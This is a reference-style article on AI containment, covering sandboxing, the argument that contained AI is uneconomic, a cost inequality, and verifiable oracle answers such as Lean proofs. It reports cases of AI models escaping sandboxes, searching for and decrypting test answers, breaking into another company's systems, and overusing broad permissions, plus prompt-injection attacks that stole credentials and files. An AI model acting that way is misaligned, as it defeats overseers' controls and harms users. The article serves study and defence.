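# Whether containing AI is economically viable, and how parts of an AI system can be contained

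## What it means to contain an AI system

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means limiting, from outside the system, what it can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. For example, a contained system may run on a computer without an internet connection, or be allowed to read a company's files but not change them. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long run untrusted programs in restricted environments. Researchers later applied it to hypothetical machines at least as intelligent as people, and AI companies now apply it to commercial products. Whether containment is economically viable is disputed. A limit that stops a harmful action may also stop a useful one, and according to an old argument, an AI system confined tightly enough to be safe would not be useful enough to be worth building.

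Writers have used "containment" to mean different things. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses the danger of testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks, before anybody understands it. It defines containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation, and keeping researchers' observations of it trustworthy. Disconnecting the computer from the internet is therefore not enough, because a program could still falsify the logs that researchers read. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" as synonyms. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) reserves "confinement" for restrictions built into an AI's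 own hardware or software, and uses "containment" for any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, including measures that the rest of society takes.

Engineers at AI companies use the term more modestly. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes containment as enforcing limits on what a system can do, rather than supervising what it does.

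### Agents, tools and sandboxes

Much of the current work on containment concerns agents. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, over many steps and with little human direction. Anthropic divides an agent into the model that does the reasoning, the instructions and guardrails around the model (the "harness"), the tools, and the environment in which everything runs. A tool is any service or program that the model can operate, such as an email account or an expenses system. Without tools, a model can read the receipts from a business trip but cannot file the expense claim. Tools also make errors more serious. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a model on its own can produce unsafe text, whereas a model with tools can search the web, read files, write code and set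 off further actions.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which untrusted code or an agent runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation, and restrict the code it can run and its effects on the outside world. Sandboxes usually also have network limits. Engineers may allow traffic only to approved addresses or cut the connection altogether, as in the offline environments for training and testing advanced models announced in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026).

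### Alignment, monitoring and the spread of technology

Containing an AI system means limiting the damage it can do without changing its aims. Alignment means changing those aims to match what its developers intend. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that a failure could do, which its engineers call the blast radius. They want containment as well as better training because training makes failures less likely but does not rule them out. On one benchmark, attackers hijacked the model Claude Opus 4.7 with planted instructions in about 0.1% of single attempts, but their success rate rose to around 5–6% when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

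In Barrett and Baum's model, a catastrophe happens only if the AI has unsafe goals and containment fails, so a container that never failed would be enough to prevent one. Babcock and colleagues, who did not expect to have such a container, saw containment as a way to test and improve systems until developers could build an AGI that learned human values and helped its creators correct it. That AGI would not need a container, but they thought developers were very unlikely to get it right on the first try.

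Monitoring means watching what a system does, and it starts to become containment when the monitor can intervene. The 2017 guidelines discuss tripwires, which shut an AI down when they detect an anomaly. Tripwires need a container around the AI, since a system with full control of its hardware could remove them. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports on similar present-day software that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape a testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such tools can stop only the problems they recognise. Anthropic's automatic approval mode for Claude Code, its programming agent, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen. Removing the network connection, by contrast, stops all traffic, so nobody has to judge which traffic is harmful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development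 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, also names monitoring, alignment and containment as separate safeguards.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has popularised a much wider meaning of containment. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, calls it "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" for controlling a technology, and asks who could prevent the technology's mass proliferation. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reports some of the policies he had in mind, including government licences for powerful AI systems, modelled on aircraft safety. These policies govern who may build or own a technology, but a licence to develop a model does not by itself limit what the model can reach once it is running. A sandbox can limit that, but it does not stop a rival from building the same model.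 The argument that containment is not economically viable concerns barriers around particular systems, though the existence of rivals matters a great deal to it.

### Restricting access and restricting capability

Suppose an office lets an AI assistant read the staff calendar but gives it no permission to send invitations. The assistant can still write an invitation, but it can't send one. This is access restriction, in which the developer or user withholds networks, files, tools, credentials or permission to act without changing the system's abilities. Security engineers generalise this as "least privilege", the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its current task needs.

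Capability restriction removes or blocks an ability of the model itself. For example, a school might buy a chemistry tutor whose developer left every text about making explosives out of the training data. The tutor may then be unable to explain how to make a bomb, even to a user with every permission the school can grant. Restoring the ability might take new training, but a web search tool could also supply the missing knowledge, so a developer who removes a capability may have to restrict access as well.

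Training a model to refuse questions about explosives is closer to alignment than to containment, because the knowledge remains in the model and the training changes only its tendency to share it.

In an early proposal for capability restriction, the 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues suggested keeping an AGI away from information that would help it escape, such as books on psychology, salesmanship and cybersecurity or the manuals for its own hardware. Babcock and colleagues thought this was more practical than keeping secrets in ordinary security work, because researchers control everything the contained system learns from. But they noted that a system able to run experiments might work out the missing facts for itself, and that a system meant to learn what people value needs much of the same information that would help it manipulate them.

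### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues describe a trade-off between how reliable a barrier is, what it costs to implement and how much computing it uses. Cutting a data centre off from outside networks puts a significant burden on developers. Emulating a processor one instruction at a time, a common technique for analysing malicious software, takes a great deal of computing. Ordinary sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) are easy to implement and use little computing, but they are less reliable. Every major product of this kind in their survey had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

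They sort containment into three grades by its burden on developers:

- **Light** containment costs about as much as developing and using a software library. The 2016 paper's example is an off-button in an accessible place, and the 2017 guidelines add firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes.
- **Medium** containment involves noticeable compromises in performance or ease of development, but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. One example is preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between one run and the next.
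- **Heavy** containment severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. Researchers might let the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions, so that it has no room to talk anyone into releasing it. It then has no room to write a report or a computer program either.

The 2016 paper defined heavy containment by its cost, while the 2017 paper defined it as containment that developers have strong theoretical reason to think even a superintelligent system could not circumvent. The two definitions cover the same mechanisms only as long as strong guarantees are expensive. That was true of the methods the authors knew, but it could change as engineering does. For example, they class a reliable mechanism that needs little computing but does not work with researchers' preferred software as medium containment until somebody fixes the incompatibility.

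The authors thought the AI research of 2016 needed light containment measures at most and was unlikely to adopt stricter ones, but they doubted that light measures would be enough for systems able to improve themselves. Sandboxes, virtual machines and network filters are still the main barriers around Anthropic's commercial agents, so those products are mostly at the light end of the scale.

### Three sources of harm

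The early papers were mainly about an AI with dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic's engineers also have to plan for misuse by users and attacks from outside. A user may intend harm, or may just run a destructive command without understanding it. An outside attacker may use conventional hacking or prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the AI will read. For example, an email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable agent may comply as if its user had asked.

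Misbehaviour by the model is the older worry, and it now has everyday examples. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic does not assume that more capable models will solve this. Although they make fewer mistakes, they are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

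A barrier works against careless users, inventive models and intruders alike. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt's set-up steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that rely on the user's intentions could not catch this, because the instructions came from the legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on readable files would have stopped it.

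### Hard cases

Containment concerns what a system can affect as well as what it can reach. A chatbot without tools cannot reach files or networks, but it can still affect the world through readers who follow its advice. This qualifies Suleyman's remark to Axios in 2023 that chatbots could say alarming things but could not actually do much. Because a system can act through people, Babcock and colleagues treated the human operator as a possible escape route. They cited an informal experiment in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others repeated the result. A handful of role-plays between people is weak evidence about machines, but Babcock and colleagues drew the cautious rule that, past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations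 with an untrusted AGI. The same risk applies to "tool AI", systems that only advise while people do the acting, which some writers have considered as an economic alternative to agents.

The next case is a coding agent in a sealed virtual machine with a single network route. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran code in much this way, and its list of approved addresses had to include Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could use that route to steal the user's files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked the destination, which was on the list. The machine was sealed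 as its designers intended, but they had limited where data could go, not what the agent could do there. Anthropic's engineers now think of approving an address as granting access to every function available there, and they have added a second filter that passes only requests carrying the session's own credentials.

Keeping a model for internal use limits its spread, which is containment in Suleyman's sense, and removes the danger of misuse by customers, but it does not limit what the model can reach inside the company. Anthropic routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. An internal model can therefore have a larger blast radius than a public one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use failed in ways the company's earlier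 tests had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access to it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

An unreleased model can also harm outsiders. OpenAI later explained that in July 2026, models it was testing, chiefly one it had never released, got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company now monitors every internal use that involves tools, because the July incident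 showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

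## The argument that a contained AI is not worth building

The argument against containment dates back to at least 2010, and most of the writers who make it give only part of it. Assembled from their texts, it has four premises:

1. An AI system is valuable only because of the effects it has on the world.
2. Restrictions that remove a system's dangerous effects remove its useful effects as well.
3. Containment is itself costly to build and run.
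4. Buyers prefer less contained systems, and rivals will offer them.

The conclusion is that containment is not economically viable. A developer who insists on it ends up with an expensive product that does little, and loses customers to less strict developers.

Almost everyone agrees that an AI is worthless if nobody can learn anything from it. People disagree about how quickly an AI becomes less useful as restrictions tighten, and whether the danger falls faster than the usefulness.

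### Leakproof worlds and concrete bunkers

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered an ideal he called the leakproof singularity. Developers would create AI systems of human level and above inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, and study them there before deciding whether to let them into ours. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version was "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system has to affect people to be useful or even interesting to them. They must at least be able to observe it, and observing it lets information out. He also expected many of the benefits to depend on more access, such as an internet connection or a physical body.

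This remark is about a perfect box, and Chalmers did not reject imperfect ones. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world would almost certainly do so, but with earlier systems he expected at least an initial period in which people could watch them without handing over any control. He recommended building AI in virtual worlds for that reason, while accepting that the hardware running the simulation would limit the AI's speed and that simulating anything like a whole physical world would take an enormous amount of processing.

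The phrase "safe but useless" comes from *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They imagine burying an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete, with nobody allowed near them. This would stop the AI from hurting anyone, but also from curing cancer. They then let the AI talk to one person, Alice, who is supposed to build new technology from its instructions. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to carry out many steps she does not understand, and she becomes in effect the AI's arms and legs. The AI does not need to trick her into releasing it, because it can already act through her, and she cannot tell instructions for a harmful machine from instructions for a wonderful one.

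Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies will not seriously try to box their systems. An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more than one that can't, and if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, the future would belong to "a more reckless actor". Another page of the supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, likewise argues that laboratories build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

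The story of Alice works only if she cannot check what she receives. That is a fair assumption about a superintelligence's inventions, but someone who asks for a summary of a contract can check it against the contract. Some answers are also easy to check even when nobody could have found them without help.

The meaning of "useless" also changes during the supplement. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an AI that can only send mathematical proofs to an automatic proof checker. They reject the idea because they cannot think of a theorem whose proof would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. But an AI that couldn't prevent this could still be a profitable product. They also argue that the chess computer Deep Blue was too narrow to change the economy, whereas people began to expect a big economic shift from AI when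 they saw how general ChatGPT was. This is an argument about narrow AIs, and restricting a general model's access does not make it narrow.

The independent researcher Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, comes closest to stating all four premises. He collected more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and combined them into one multilayered design. He estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people might have to work on it for years, at a cost of billions of dollars, and that new forms of AI could make it obsolete immediately. He also argued that a very well isolated AI would be "rather useless" except for abstract mathematics, and that confining one project's AI would give an advantage to less careful projects. The cost is a rough guess, not based on a budgeted design, but Turchin had no motive to exaggerate the problem, since he was proposing the system himself.

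Some critics of containment, such as Yampolskiy, object instead that it will eventually fail, which could be true even if it cost nothing. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports general agreement that restricted environments, off-switches and tripwires are at best temporary measures against a superintelligence. The forum post *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?* treats the loss of usefulness as a minor objection where safety is concerned, but concedes that the loss may weaken companies' incentive to contain their systems.

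### Gwern's case against tool AI

The most detailed argument that restricted systems will lose to freer ones is an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In it, Gwern argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky observed that software such as Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would instead carry out the action it judged best. He thought developers could limit even a very advanced AI to displaying its results, and that such an AI would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

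Gwern makes two claims against this. One is that agents have an economic advantage because they are better at acting. People would rather be driven to their destination than given excellent directions. If a person has to approve each step, the process can go no faster than that person, however fast the AI becomes. The person may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", in which humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain.

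He also claims that acting makes a system more intelligent, so tools will be worse even at answering questions. He defines "action" very broadly. It includes a neural network selecting which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, or which examples to train on, as well as requesting new data or adjusting its own design. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns more from another cat than from another dog, so it benefits from being able to request one. In a textbook toy problem, choosing examples well reduces the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of 1%, ignoring constant factors, that means about seven examples instead of about a hundred.

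Very little of this requires access to the outside world. A program can choose its own training examples on a computer with no network connection. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern gives it as an example of learning from an external environment, but the opponent and the board were both inside the computer. In his YouTube example, the company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained on the longer-term effects of its recommendations. The researcher who led the work called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system still only chose which videos to show, so it had no more access than the old one.

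A few of Gwern's cases do need contact with the world, at least during training, such as a classifier that searches the web for informative pictures and a robot arm that learns to grip by trying. On the whole, though, his second claim is a reason to train systems by trial and error, and a developer can accept it and still restrict what the finished system can access.

Recent experience supports him about training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards, is producing major gains in capability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that this training lets models do tasks they could not do before, however much computing they used on the answer. Developers can do much of this training in artificial environments. OpenAI's move to offline training suggests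 that a leading laboratory does not consider a live internet connection essential.

A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another way for a tool to turn into an agent. Suppose the tool's owner asks it for a realistic plan to achieve a goal with the fewest resources. The most powerful resource the owner has may be the AI itself, so the best plan will often be to let the AI pursue the goal directly. One commenter replied that a tool told to do one finite task and then stop would not do this. Another answered that the tool could stop after producing its plan, but the plan could still be to turn it into an agent. Someone with authority over the system would still have to accept the plan, and would be more tempted to if the restrictions were costing a lot.

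### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can decline to take any action except communicating. It therefore does as well as a tool when other actions don't help, and better when they do.

If a set of options *T* is contained in a larger set *A*, the best option in *A* is at least as good as the best option in *T*. But the user gets whichever option the agent picks, which may not be the best one. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. The argument also requires that the agent pursue what its user wants and that having the extra options have no downside.

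In experiments, AI agents sometimes used broader permissions than they needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios in which an agent could complete a task with any of six tools, three with modest permissions and three with broad ones. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads calendars or one that opens the user's whole workspace, including emails and files. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, and the worst did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

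The researchers also made the modest tools fail temporarily, with connection errors unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. The better models therefore come fairly close to meeting Gwern's condition, though less so when tools fail. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem substantially with further training, so it may shrink in later models.

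Extra options can also make the work worse. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models documents from 52 professional fields and a series of edits, each followed by its reverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them again. A perfect model would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 71.5% for similarity to the original without tools, and 68.3% when it could read files, write files and run code. Across the four models tested both ways, tools lowered the score by an average of 6 points. With tools, the models made 8 to 12 calls per task and processed two to five times as much text, and long inputs tend to degrade their performance.

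These results refute the claim that an agent can *always* match a tool, but they are weak evidence of how large the gap is today. Laban and colleagues used a basic harness, and the best of the four models lost only half as much as the average. Better harnesses and newer models may have closed the gap.

Other work suggests that a moderate number of tools is best. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) found that a model with too few available actions cannot resolve ambiguities, while one with too many is more prone to cascading errors. According to *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), tools help most when the model lacks information it needs to answer a question, and hurt when something it retrieves overrides a correct answer it already had. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, concludes that adding tools, agents or reasoning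 effort does not always improve reliability and sometimes reduces it. A developer who removes a tool that an agent uses badly loses nothing and may improve the product.

The condition that the agent wants what its user wants is the hardest to satisfy. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a person should delegate decisions to an AI whose beliefs and values may differ from the person's own. The conditions for being willing to delegate every possible decision are extremely demanding. Even if the two share values, the person must "totally trust" the AI, meaning that on learning that the AI expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the person must also expect it to be at least *t*, for every quantity and every *t*. If their values may differ, those values must also be very nearly aligned.

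Delegating particular kinds of decision is much easier to justify. Many people let a financial adviser invest their money despite the fees, because the adviser knows more than they do. Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's "reach", the options available to it. An agent with more reach faces different problems than its user would have, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, and some may be worse. Extra reach is therefore valuable under some conditions and harmful under others, which the superset argument leaves out.

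Economists have long treated the freedom of an agent, usually an employee or a subordinate body, as a quantity to optimise. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) describes how narrowing the agent's discretion limits choices that go against the principal's interests but also makes decisions less responsive to circumstances. Given this trade-off, neither complete freedom nor complete confinement is the obvious starting point.

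### Barak's reply about specialisation

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, disputes the link between acting and intelligence. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no aims of its own. Barak thinks of a language model trained to predict text as a forklift for intelligence that people, or an AI agent built on top of it, can use for their own purposes. Responding to Gwern in a comment below the post, he suggests that the underlying predictor would account for 99.9% of the computing in a stock-trading agent based on GPT-4, and the adaptations that made it an agent would account for the rest. Training on static data can run through trillions of steps, which would be impossible if the model had to take an action and wait for a reward each time.

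Barak's argument is about specialisation. He accepts that agents are useful and that companies will build them, and he says he does not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. His reply therefore does not refute Gwern's first claim. A commenter added that a predictor is easy to convert into an agent and that competition encourages people to do it.

Barak's 99.9% is also out of date, though prediction still takes much of the computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took 17% of the computing in one complete training pipeline, excluding the generation of training data, and predicts that the share will grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed computing budget between prediction and reinforcement learning. For a very small model, the best share for reinforcement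 learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. But the model first needed enough training in prediction, and starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for a lack of it.

If much of a system's ability lies in a part that only makes predictions, developers can restrict the part that acts and leave most of the ability intact. Containment therefore seems to sacrifice less ability on Barak's view than on Gwern's, though Barak was not writing about containment.

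### Turchin's range of safe operation

Turchin proposes controlling an AI's capability the way operators control a nuclear reactor, where they hold the chain reaction at a steady level instead of letting it grow or stopping it. He thinks there is a range in which a system is capable enough to be useful but still predictable enough for confinement to work. He puts this range at around the level of ten people working together, and expects a system equivalent to more than a thousand people to break most of the defences he lists.

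Neither figure is based on measurement. Turchin calls the ten an intuitive bet, based on how many people one boss typically supervises in a small organisation. It is also unclear how to count when a company can run many copies of the same model, and he says his design would not work for distributed or swarm-like systems. The proposal's useful idea is that the two thresholds are separate. The "safe but useless" argument requires that AI is already uncontainable by the time it becomes useful, and Turchin sees no reason to assume this.

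Turchin would also ration the use of the most capable systems. Suppose an AI that answers questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a tragic error each time. The chance of it answering 1,000 questions without one is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. The remaining 10% risk may be acceptable if the error is an expensive accident, but it is appalling if the error would end civilisation. The same error rate rules out mass-market use, because a service that answered a million questions would be practically certain to make a tragic error. Rationing suits a few very valuable questions, such as Turchin's example of asking an advanced AI once for the code of a narrower program, which then does the long search for life-extending drugs.

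### Containment as an inequality

Let *V* be the value that a system would produce in a year without containment, and *L* the loss if it causes a serious accident. Let *p* be the chance of that loss without containment and *q* the chance with it. Containment preserves a share *u* of the value and costs *k* a year to run. Without containment the owner can expect *V* − *pL*, and with it *uV* − *k* − *qL*. Containment pays when the second amount is larger, which after rearranging means:

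(*p* − *q*)*L* > (1 − *u*)*V* + *k*

The left side is the expected loss that containment prevents. The right side is the cost of containment, which is the value given up plus the running cost. Restrictions that make the AI less useful lower *u*, expensive barriers raise *k*, and losing customers to a less restricted rival lowers *u* further.

The table applies this to an imaginary company whose agent handles customer accounts. All the figures are invented. In one case the company limits the agent to the records and functions it needs, and in the other it isolates the agent almost completely.

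| Illustrative figures | Limited access | Near-total isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Value without containment (*V*) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss from a serious accident (*L*) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Yearly chance without containment (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Yearly chance with containment (*q*) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of value kept (*u*) | 90% | 30% |
| Running cost (*k*) | $0.5 million | $2 million |
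| Expected loss prevented | $4 million | $4.9 million |
| Value given up plus running cost | $1.5 million | $9 million |
| Result | Pays, by $2.5 million | Does not pay, by $4.1 million |

Near-total isolation is safer, but the extra safety is worth only $0.9 million a year and costs $7.5 million. Containment with limited access would be worth its cost as long as the agent kept more than 65% of its value.

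The isolated agent is still worth $0.9 million, which is its expected value of $3 million minus $2 million in running costs and $0.1 million in expected losses. The company would prefer the uncontained agent, which is worth $5 million, but if a law or an insurer ruled that out, the isolated agent would still be better than none. An agent that is not worth containing can therefore still be worth building in contained form. The contained agent is not worth building only when *uV* is less than *k* + *qL*.

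The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company would pay only $30 million of the $100 million and its customers would bear the rest. Limited access would then cost the company $1.5 million but prevent only $1.2 million of its own expected losses, so it would leave the agent uncontained, even though the company and its customers together would be better off with containment.

For a catastrophe on the scale that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, *L* is so large that reducing the catastrophe's probability even slightly would justify giving up a great deal of value. Usefulness matters much less than whether containment reduces the probability at all. They believe a superintelligence doing useful work would be about as dangerous inside a box as outside it, which would make *q* close to *p* and the left side close to zero. If they are right, containment fails even when it sacrifices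 little value. Turchin's upper threshold is a guess about where this begins to happen.

For ordinary commercial systems, the dispute is mostly about *u*. The definition of containment determines *u* only at the extremes. It is zero for an AI under a dozen metres of concrete, which has no effects, and one for an AI without restrictions, which keeps all its value. The definition doesn't determine *u* for restrictions in between unless every useful effect is also dangerous, and to the same degree. In the calendar example from Yang and colleagues, taking away the tool that opens the whole workspace removes a danger without changing the answer. Alice's machine is the opposite case, since the same instructions contain both the benefit and the danger.

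Both kinds of task exist, so the second premise is not true of all work, but it may still be true of much valuable work. Yang and colleagues cannot say how much, because they deliberately built scenarios in which the modest tools were sufficient. Counting tasks would not be enough either, because an agent could lose more than half of its value by losing access to the 5% of tasks that customers mainly pay for.

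## When a confined AI's answers can be checked

An AI system has to affect the world to be worth anything, but the effect can be as small as giving one answer to a person outside. That person needs a reason to rely on the answer. Alice, in Yudkowsky and Soares' story, had no way to check her instructions, but people can check some other kinds of answer. An AI that nobody trusts could give such answers while tightly confined, and the confinement need not make them less valuable.

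### Finding and checking

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The result of that check doesn't depend on where the answer came from, even if the source was a hostile AI. With ordinary methods, the difference in effort between finding and checking grows quickly as the numbers get longer.

Computers can also check mathematical proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that software generally does the checking. Lean, a widely used program for this, dates from 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Every Lean proof has to pass a small trusted component called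 the kernel.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. It does not matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. An unreliable model needs more attempts, but the proofs that pass are as valid as anyone else's.

The checker must be sound, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote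 a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. A more capable AI does not require a different checker, so engineers can keep improving the same one without having to understand the AI.

### Oracles

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. It could use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail the people who read them, or give advice whose side effects eventually led to its release.

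Most of these dangers depend on a person reading the answer. If the oracle's output goes only to a proof checker, and people see only whether the checker accepted it, the oracle has no one to persuade. It could then do harm only by exploiting a flaw in the checker.

The 2025 forum post *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?* makes the commercial case for a less restricted oracle, one limited to text and images. The post concedes that this oracle would be less valuable and harder to sell than an unconfined system, but still expects it to earn its developers "hundreds of billions, if not trillions of dollars". It gives no calculation for this figure. Its examples are materials science, pharmaceuticals and mathematics, and it asks readers to imagine drug development becoming as easy as prompting ChatGPT and starting trials. But those trials are how a drug is checked, and they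 take years. An untrusted oracle would be much more useful in mathematics, where checking an answer can take minutes.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could read carefully. One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that develop Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

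They had to establish four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The reasoning is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

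People had to read only the statement, which is short. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces it in a few lines of code. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. The proof, which settled a problem that had been open for 167 years, fills 61.6 gigabytes in the form that the checkers read. Con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another checker took about 28 minutes on 80. That is roughly 3.5 and 37 hours of work for a single thread.

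Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, but fixed programs produced the verdicts, so Anthropic's AI was not marking its own work. Sutherland also published the files and instructions so that others could repeat the checks.

Checking a proof can also expose the person outside to code the AI wrote, because compiling a Lean project runs code from it. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran the final checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not reach them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, describes a similar precaution with an earlier AI-written proof. The writer put the code in a sandbox before compiling it because, in theory, it could have deleted every file on the machine.

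That earlier proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, shows that checking can take work that the Riemann example leaves out. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and verifying it took months of painstaking work, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). An answer is easy to check only in a form that a machine can read, and translating a proof into that form used to take years. Claude translated this one in 11 days, largely autonomously, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way. AI has increased both the amount of work that needs checking and the amount that people can check easily.

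### Proofs about software

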